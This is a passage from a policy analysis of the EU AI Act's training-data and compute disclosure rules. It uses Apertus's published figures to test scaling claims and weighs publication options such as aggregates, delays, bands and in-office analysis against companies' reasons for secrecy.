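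A few providers add a figure for the amount of training data. Bria, which makes image models, wrote "up to 19.2 billion tokens" and "479 million images". The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5 of Apertus, gives 17 trillion tokens. An outsider can estimate the training compute of a dense model from such a figure and a published parameter count.

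### Finding and using the summaries

No official register collects the summaries, according to Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin have been looking for them provider by provider. Their *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes summaries they found only by accident, including some from Google, Anthropic and Mistral. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack a required one. The AI Office's requests in August also went to companies that had published no summaries.

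Some summaries cover several models. Google used one summary for a whole family even where the models differed significantly, according to the AI Accountability Lab. Anyone studying scaling would then have one ticked box for the amount of training data across models of different sizes, and couldn't tell how much went into each.

The lab also grades the summaries. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the first version of Apertus an A and an A+. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed the grading method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They based it on the summary's legal purpose, which is to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A top grade therefore doesn't mean the summary gives a precise amount of data.

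For a study of scaling, the section on synthetic data may be more useful than the size bands. A provider that trained its model on another model's output must name that model if it is on the market, and otherwise describe it. Outsiders could use this to identify and exclude distilled models, whose recorded compute is too low for their performance. But the answers are often vague, and the provider of Apertus 1.5 ticked "yes" in its summary without naming any model.

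Open Future, a digital policy organisation, proposed a template with precise figures for the size and composition of each dataset, and criticises the European Commission for accepting broad ranges. The Commission says it asked for detail only where people need it to exercise their rights, in order to protect trade secrets. A copyright holder mainly needs to know whether a company used a particular website or database, which the total number of tokens doesn't show. But the Commission also lists scientific research among the summary's purposes, and the total is useful to researchers.

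### What companies disclose voluntarily

The Code of Practice encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation "in whole or in part", according to AGORA's copy of the transparency chapter, so a signatory can consider publishing, decide against it, and still follow this part of the Code.

Large developers have become less open by at least one measure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from an average of 58 the year before. Stricter criteria may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Bommasani, who co-wrote the index, also helped write the Form.

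The Act does not create a register of published Forms either, so any other Forms would be as scattered as the summaries. Developers of open models more often publish the same figures in a technical report, as the developers of K2-Horizon and A.X K2 did.

### The figures for Apertus

Apertus is a language model from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers provide an EU Code of Practice document with the model, although the Swiss National AI Institute states in the summary for version 1.5 that it has not signed the Code. The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives the main figures that a Form would contain. The table shows them for the larger of the two models.

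| Quantity | Published figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | Anyone can count them in the published weights |
| Training data | 15 trillion tokens | The scripts for reconstructing the data are public |
| Training compute | 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × P × D gives 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware time | About 6 million GPU-hours | The reported speed implies 5.8 million |
| Training energy | 5 GWh | 6 million GPU-hours at the assumed power give 3.4 GWh |

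The compute figure is 7% higher than the simple formula gives. The developers used a more detailed calculation, which made a similar difference for Llama 3.1 405B. There is no sign of repeated data or a large amount of hidden later training.

The hardware figures are consistent too. With 4,096 chips running, each processed 723 tokens per second. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take about 59 days, or 5.8 million GPU-hours. Dividing the compute by 6 million GPU-hours gives about 312 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. The Swiss computer's GH200 chips contain a processor of the same generation as the H100, and this speed is about 32% of an H100's peak, well within the usual range.

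The developers' energy figure of 5 GWh is based on more GPU-hours than the 6 million they report. They assumed that each chip drew 560 watts and that 4,096 chips ran for 90 days, which comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours. They thought training would realistically take 90 days with interruptions and other overheads. At the same wattage, 6 million GPU-hours comes to 3.4 GWh. The developers say the 6 million leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems, so the chips probably used more than 3.4 GWh.

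Both numbers are estimates of the energy used by the same training run, but one is almost 50% higher. An outsider can work out why only because the developers published the assumed power, the number of chips and the duration. A Form with "5,000 MWh" and a short description of the method might not have been enough.

For version 1.5, the difference is larger. The developers trained the existing models further, on text as well as images and audio. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts the logged training runs at about 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 GWh. These figures exclude post-training, evaluation, small test runs and some phases without logs. The whole project received 9 million GPU-hours, which would be about 5 GWh. A company could report either energy figure as the energy use of its new model, although the larger is more than four times the smaller.

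The law probably did not require Apertus's developers to document any of these quantities, because they released the model under a permissive open-source licence and its training compute would be below 10^25 FLOP even if the estimate were 30% too low.

### A scaling check with public figures

Outsiders can use Apertus to test a scaling claim, because its developers trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens. The smaller model used about a ninth of the compute. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, gives both models' average scores on six language-understanding tests, along with scores for other developers' models.

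| Models | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8B and 70B | 65.8 | 67.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 65.4 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 64.4 | 69.8 | 5.4 |

The gains for Apertus and Llama look tiny for roughly nine times as many parameters, but these tests may be poor at distinguishing between models of this quality. The larger Apertus model did worse than the smaller one on one of the six tests, a set of school science questions called ARC.

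Loss would be a better measure. The Apertus developers released the models as they were after pre-training, together with copies saved at intermediate points, so anyone with enough computing power can measure their loss on the same text. The Form does not make this possible. According to the corrected scaling law, the larger model's loss should be about 0.09 lower, although the exact difference depends on the text and the tokeniser.

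Apertus's two model sizes are too few to fit a new scaling law. The copies saved during training can't fully replace separate runs, because a model stopped partway usually has a higher loss than one whose training schedule was designed to end there. Apertus also took far less compute to train than the leading commercial models, so it can't show whether scaling still works at their size.

### Legal routes to more publication

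The Commission could change the template for the summary without amending the Act, and has promised to review it where necessary in light of experience and new technology. Narrower bands, or a token count to one significant figure, would be a modest change. Outsiders could then estimate the training compute of a dense model if they knew its parameter count, but large companies do not usually publish that figure. The template is unlikely to be extended to compute or energy, because Article 53(1)(d) covers only "the content used for training".

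Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII by delegated act as technology develops. It could add active parameters, compute for each stage of training or final loss to Annex XI. These additions would fill the most serious gaps in the Form, but outsiders still could not check anything, because the documentation would go only to the AI Office on request. If the Commission added compute to Annex XII instead, many downstream providers would see it, subject to confidentiality. The Parliament and the Council would probably have to change Article 53 itself to make publication compulsory.

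If companies agreed, a revised Code of Practice could commit signatories to publishing their compute figures. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code. How much outsiders learned would depend on which companies signed. The existing Code shows how hard such a commitment is to negotiate. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that several members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing provisions on public transparency to be removed at a late stage.

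Researchers can also request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by the EU institutions. There are three obstacles:

- The Commission must already hold the document, which rules out any Form it has not requested.
- The regulation protects commercial interests and the purpose of investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission normally consults the company before releasing its document.
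- The AI Act adds its own confidentiality rules in Article 78.

In other areas, such as merger control, the EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that releasing the documents in a case file would cause harm. It is unclear whether they would accept the same presumption for the AI Act. EU law favours disclosure of information on emissions into the environment, but a training run's electricity consumption is not itself an emission, and that rule does not override the protection of investigations.

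An access request could more plausibly produce the number of notifications the Commission has received, or redacted copies of them. The number would show whether more models are passing the threshold, but not how far above it they are. If the Commission released a notified compute figure, an outsider could use it to check a claim about one model's training run.

### The data-centre precedent

The EU already collects sensitive energy figures from companies and publishes them only in aggregate. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power report their energy consumption, water use and other figures each year to a European database. This information should be public under the directive, except where the law protects business secrets. But the more detailed rules for the database keep each site's figures confidential, and the Commission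 publishes aggregates for the member states and the EU.

The AI Office could do something similar by publishing the total training compute or energy of all the models released in a year. This would show roughly how much of both the industry devotes to released models. It would not show whether individual training runs are growing, as an invented example illustrates:

| Models released | Total compute | Largest run |
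|---|---|---|
| Year 1: ten models at 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Year 2: ten at 10^25 and one at 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

The largest run grew fivefold while the total stayed the same. Publishing the median and the largest value alongside the total would reveal that growth, but the largest value belongs to one company, and most people in the industry could guess which one.

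A total also protects companies less when there are few of them. Suppose three companies used 6 × 10^26, 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP for their largest models, and the AI Office published the sum of 7.5 × 10^26. The second company could subtract its own figure and conclude that the first had used at most 6.5 × 10^26. That is only 8% too high, well within the 30% margin the Commission allows in the first company's own report.

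To avoid revealing individual contributors' figures, statistical offices withhold a total that has too few contributors or that one contributor dominates. The data-centre database covers many sites, so useful totals can still be published under such rules. For frontier models, the AI Office might have to withhold the figures people most want to see.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep these figures secret. A competitor that knows how many parameters a model uses for each token can estimate what the model costs to run, and therefore how far its owner could cut prices. If the competitor also knows the amount of data and compute, it can see which balance between them worked without paying for the experiments needed to find it. A series of compute figures might reveal how quickly a company is expanding and when its next model is likely to appear.

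Security is another argument against publishing compute figures. If the public record showed that a dangerous capability had appeared at a certain amount of compute, a hostile government would know roughly how large a project it needed. It would learn little from the total alone about how to build the model, so the argument is stronger for withholding training methods than for withholding compute figures.

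Publishing the figures could make them less accurate. A company that reports confidentially to a regulator has little to gain from choosing a high or low figure within the 30% margin. If investors, customers and journalists could read the figure, the company might choose a high one to look powerful or a low one to look efficient.

The usual reply is that competitors already know a good deal, because they can hire each other's staff, talk to the same chip suppliers and make their own estimates. The public has to rely on outside estimates that may be wrong by a factor of three or more. On this view, secrecy mostly keeps the figures from researchers. This is convincing for a rough compute total, but less so for active parameters and data details, which are harder to guess. Some developers of open models publish everything, but this does not prove that others have no reason for secrecy. Apertus,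 for example, had public funding, and its developers wanted others to copy it.

### Publishing after a delay

A model's compute figure loses commercial value as the model ages. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest run in any year will use 25 times as much compute as the largest run two years earlier. If compute figures were published two years after a model's release, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 would become public in August 2027.

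Figures published after a delay would let outsiders check claims about past models. They could confirm whether GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, if OpenAI documents both, and repeat studies of compute and benchmark scores with better data. They could not check claims about a model released last month, and investors and policymakers often care most about recent models.

Delaying publication protects some details better than others. A company may use the same data recipe or architecture for several generations of models, so an old description could still help a competitor. Publishing only the amount of compute and the number of parameters and tokens would reduce this risk, though it would also reveal the balance between them.

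### Publishing compute in bands

The Form already uses bands for some recipients, and providers could publish each model's compute the same way.

Compute bands would work well for estimating how much benchmark scores rise with compute, because they largely avoid the random errors in outside estimates that flatten the fitted line. If models are spread evenly within each band, an analyst can use the midpoint without making the slope too low on average, although the estimate becomes less precise.

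The loss of precision depends on the width of the bands. Suppose the models are spread evenly from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, the true slope is 0.79 and other differences between models have a standard deviation of 0.5 points of log-odds, as in the earlier calculations.

| Published compute | Same precision as exact figures for |
|---|---|
| Bands half a power of ten wide (about threefold) | 89% of the models |
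| Bands a full power of ten wide | 62% of the models |

Threefold bands would therefore reduce precision about as much as losing one model in nine. They would still show whether the largest runs were growing fivefold a year, because a fivefold increase always raises the figure by at least one band.

Bands are much less informative for a single pair of models. If one model were in the band from 3.2 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and the other in the next band up, the second could have used anywhere from almost the same compute to ten times as much. An outsider could check which run was larger but not whether the improvement was large relative to the extra compute. Companies would also have an incentive to stay just above or below a boundary, and the 30% margin would give them some room to choose their band.

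### Analysis inside the AI Office

The AI Office could instead analyse the exact figures itself and publish only the results, such as the slope, its margin of error and the number of models. This would reveal much less about any one company than publishing the figures would. It might also be the only way to use the details that companies guard most closely, including the descriptions of their training methods.

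Outsiders would learn the answer to a scaling question, but they could not check it. They would have to trust that the AI Office had compared figures that were truly comparable, and they couldn't try a different definition of compute or see whether one unusual model had determined the result. The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws differed because of such choices.

The AI Office could make its analysis easier to trust by letting outside researchers write the code. The researchers would publish their method in advance and test the code on invented data, and the Office would run it on the real figures. This would let the researchers check the method, though not the figures. Statistical agencies use similar arrangements for research on confidential business records.

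Repeated analyses can leak information. If the Office published a slope in March and another in April after adding one new model, a competitor that knew the benchmark scores might be able to work out the new model's compute. Publishing once a year, with rounded results and several models added at a time, would make this harder.

The Office would also need a supervisory reason for the analysis, most naturally a revision of the 10^25 threshold. The Parliament and the Council can block such a revision, so they could reasonably ask to see the evidence first.
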